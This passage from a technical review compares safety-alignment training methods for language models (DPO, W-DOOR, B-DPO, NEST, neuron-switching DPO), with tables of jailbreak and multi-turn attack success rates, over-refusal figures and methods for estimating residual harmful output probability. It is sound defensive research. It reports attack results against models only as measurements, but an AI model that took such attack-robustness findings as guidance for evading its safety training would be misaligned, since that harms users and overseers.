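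This matters for the total probability of harmful answers because supervised training on one answer takes probability from every other answer. In the earlier four-token example, let B (0.20) be the refusal, D (0.01) the harmful answer in the training data, and A (0.70) a harmful answer that is not in the data. Pushing B up and D down equally, as DPO does, reduces A to 0.52, while supervised training on B alone with the same step size reduces A to 0.39.

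W-DOOR also weights the tokens of the refusal:

$$
w_t = \left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}\right)^{1/\tau}
$$

W-DOOR weights each token by comparing its probability under a model π* with its probability under the reference model, both given the preceding text. π* stands for an ideally safe model, and in practice the paper uses one trained with DPO. With τ = 5, a token that is 32 times as likely under π* as under the reference model gets a weight of 2. Words such as "cannot" therefore count for more than words that fit any answer. W-DOOR also applies NPO to each harmful token separately, so a few tokens that are already nearly impossible no longer stop training from lowering the probability of the others.

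The training data combined 400 dangerous prompts with 400 ordinary instructions. The table gives attack success rates and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with Llama-3-8B first and Gemma-2-2B second. The automated attacks use questions from HarmBench, which was not used for training data.

| Training | Continues a harmful beginning | Two automated attacks, average | Multi-turn conversations | HellaSwag |
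|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% / 34.6% | 25.3% / 14.4% | 52.1% / 55.4% | 57.7% / 53.6% |
| Supervised refusals | 7.1% / 1.0% | 14.0% / 8.8% | 51.1% / 50.5% | 56.4% / 51.3% |
| DPO | 21.0% / 6.0% | 13.6% / 9.8% | 52.1% / 44.6% | 56.4% / 47.8% |
| DOOR | 5.5% / 0.9% | 9.4% / 6.1% | 48.9% / 52.5% | 56.5% / 50.4% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% / 0.5% | 9.1% / 6.2% | 44.7% / 34.7% | 57.3% / 50.7% |

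DOOR and W-DOOR were more robust than DPO on nearly every test and kept at least as much general ability. But the comparison with DPO does not isolate the effect of suppressing harmful responses, because DOOR also trains refusals differently. The row for supervised refusals is a better comparison, because DOOR adds only NPO to that training. Adding NPO reduced the success of the automated attacks by about a third and made little difference in multi-turn conversations.

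That is a much smaller effect than Zhang, Yang and colleagues found. Supervised training was a stronger baseline here because it taught the model to abandon a harmful answer partway through. NPO's penalty also weakens early with β = 0.5. The automated attacks were designed against the original models and reused on the trained ones, which made the test easier to pass.

The over-refusal results are hard to interpret. Every model in the table, including the untrained ones, refused about 40% or more of the XSTest prompts. The paper counts 350 safe prompts, but XSTest has only 250. If the evaluation included unsafe prompts by mistake, many of those refusals would be correct.

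### Balancing the two responses

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's pairs but change the balance between the two responses. Their method, B-DPO, uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token of the response. If I_w and I_l are the values for the chosen and rejected responses, B-DPO multiplies DPO's push-up and push-down weights by

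$$
\lambda_w = \frac{2I_l^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2I_w^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}
$$

with α = 1.5. The response with the higher mutual information gets the smaller weight, to avoid overfitting to it.

On unsafe prompts, the safe response tended to have the higher mutual information. If it is twice the harmful response's, λ_w is 0.52 and λ_l is 1.48, so B-DPO pushes the harmful response down almost three times as hard as it pushes the safe one up. B-DPO is then an asymmetric penalty, and the rate equations predict a greater risk that both responses become less likely. Zhao and colleagues do not report the log-probabilities needed to test this prediction.

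Three models trained on 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs were tested on StrongReject, a separate set of harmful requests. The table shows the share of safe answers.

| Model | Before training | DPO | SafeDPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 80.51% | 84.03% | 86.50% | 92.01% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.12% | 70.29% | 72.20% | 73.48% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67.52% | 78.85% | 80.51% | 85.62% |

Zhao and colleagues report a safety gain of 8.01% on Qwen2, though the gain over DPO in their results table is 7.98 percentage points. This gain does not show the effect of suppression alone, because the weights for pushing harmful responses down and safe responses up always add up to 2, so increasing one reduces the other. The new weights alone added only 1.3 points. Most of the gain appeared when they combined the weights with a factor that restores DPO's overall update strength.

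A side experiment bears more directly on unseen responses. It ran plain DPO separately on the half of the pairs with small gaps in mutual information and the half with large gaps. Training on the large-gap half produced larger margins but less safe models than training on the small-gap half, so a large margin on the training pairs is a poor guide to how a model treats responses outside the data.

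### How long the effect lasts

An independent test of W-DOOR was less favourable. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, trained Gemma-2-2B using W-DOOR's published settings, then tested it on unsafe SORRY-Bench requests reworded in ten ways. W-DOOR reduced the share of these requests that the model fulfilled from 41.6% to only 35.4%, although the original W-DOOR training data included SORRY-Bench prompts. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2 to 9 out of 100.

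Their own method addresses a different weakness, which is that refusals can depend on a few neurons. During DPO training, it gradually switches off the neurons most closely linked to refusals, so that other parts of the network have to take over. It then restores those neurons. The share of fulfilled requests fell to 13.2%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only to 4, partly because the training data included other XSTest prompts.

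Without the switching-off step, the method is plain DPO. On a test that disables refusal-related neurons, the harmfulness score was 0.71 for the original Gemma model, 0.52 after plain DPO and 0.23 after the full method. Both trained models used the same loss, so the experiment provides little evidence about suppression itself. It shows that penalising the same texts with the same loss can produce very different levels of safety.

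In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested whether safe behaviour survives later training on harmless data. They argue that models learn and lose stock refusals easily because the reply is nearly the same whatever the request. Their method, NEST, replaces stock refusals with safe responses that address the particular request. For DPO, NEST samples 50 answers from the model, chooses one that is safe and helpful, and normally rejects the most harmful one.

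The table shows the share of harmful answers after DPO and after further fine-tuning on Alpaca's ordinary instructions.

| Model | Training pairs | After DPO | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.06% | 75.4% |
| Mistral-7B | NEST | 0.19% | 71.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | NEST | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 66.3% | 86.8% |
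| Alpaca-7B | NEST | 58.1% | 84.4% |

DPO almost eliminated Mistral's harmful answers, but they came back after further training that was not meant to teach anything harmful. The model had evidently kept the ability to write them. NEST helped only a little, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of suppression, because NEST changes both the chosen and the rejected responses.

### Measuring harmful mass directly

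A direct estimate of the remaining harmful mass requires fresh samples from the trained model. For a prompt x, the harmful mass is

$$
H(x) = \sum_{y} h(y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)
$$

where h(y) is 1 if a judge finds the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The share of harmful answers in a large random sample estimates H(x). A harmless ratio based on one random answer per prompt estimates the average over prompts, but it cannot show which prompts remain risky.

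The answers have to be random samples, because greedy decoding, which many evaluations use, always picks the most likely next token and can miss harmful answers entirely. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) sampled 1,024 answers per prompt and found considerably more toxicity than greedy decoding revealed.

Small probabilities matter because people can ask repeatedly. If H(x) is 0.1%, a person who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. But 100 harmless samples in a row only rule out rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) needed at least 100 samples for each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, or at least a million answers in all.

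Importance sampling is cheaper. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws answers from a less safe model, q, and corrects for the difference:

$$
\hat H(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(y_i)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}
$$

If the trained model answers harmfully 0.1% of the time and q does so half the time, 1,000 samples from q contain about 500 harmful answers instead of one. The weights then scale the estimate back to 0.1%. The estimate can be far too low if q rarely produces the kinds of harmful answer that the trained model still gives, such as the paraphrases that remained after NPO.

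The choice of prompts also matters. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely severe behaviour is over a defined distribution of prompts, using as few as 200 evaluations. The paper applies the method to excessive use of computing resources, not to harmful instructions.

To settle this question, researchers could train copies of one model on the same preference pairs, keeping the loss weight on the safe responses fixed and varying only the weight on lowering the probability of the harmful ones. They would then estimate the total probability of harmful responses to the training prompts, to reworded versions and to new questions, counting nonsense separately from safe answers. If this total stays level while the log-ratios of the harmful responses in the training data fall, the loss has suppressed only those responses.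 If the total also falls on new questions, without a matching rise in nonsense, the suppression has generalised. Repeating the estimates after further training on harmless data would show whether the effect lasts.
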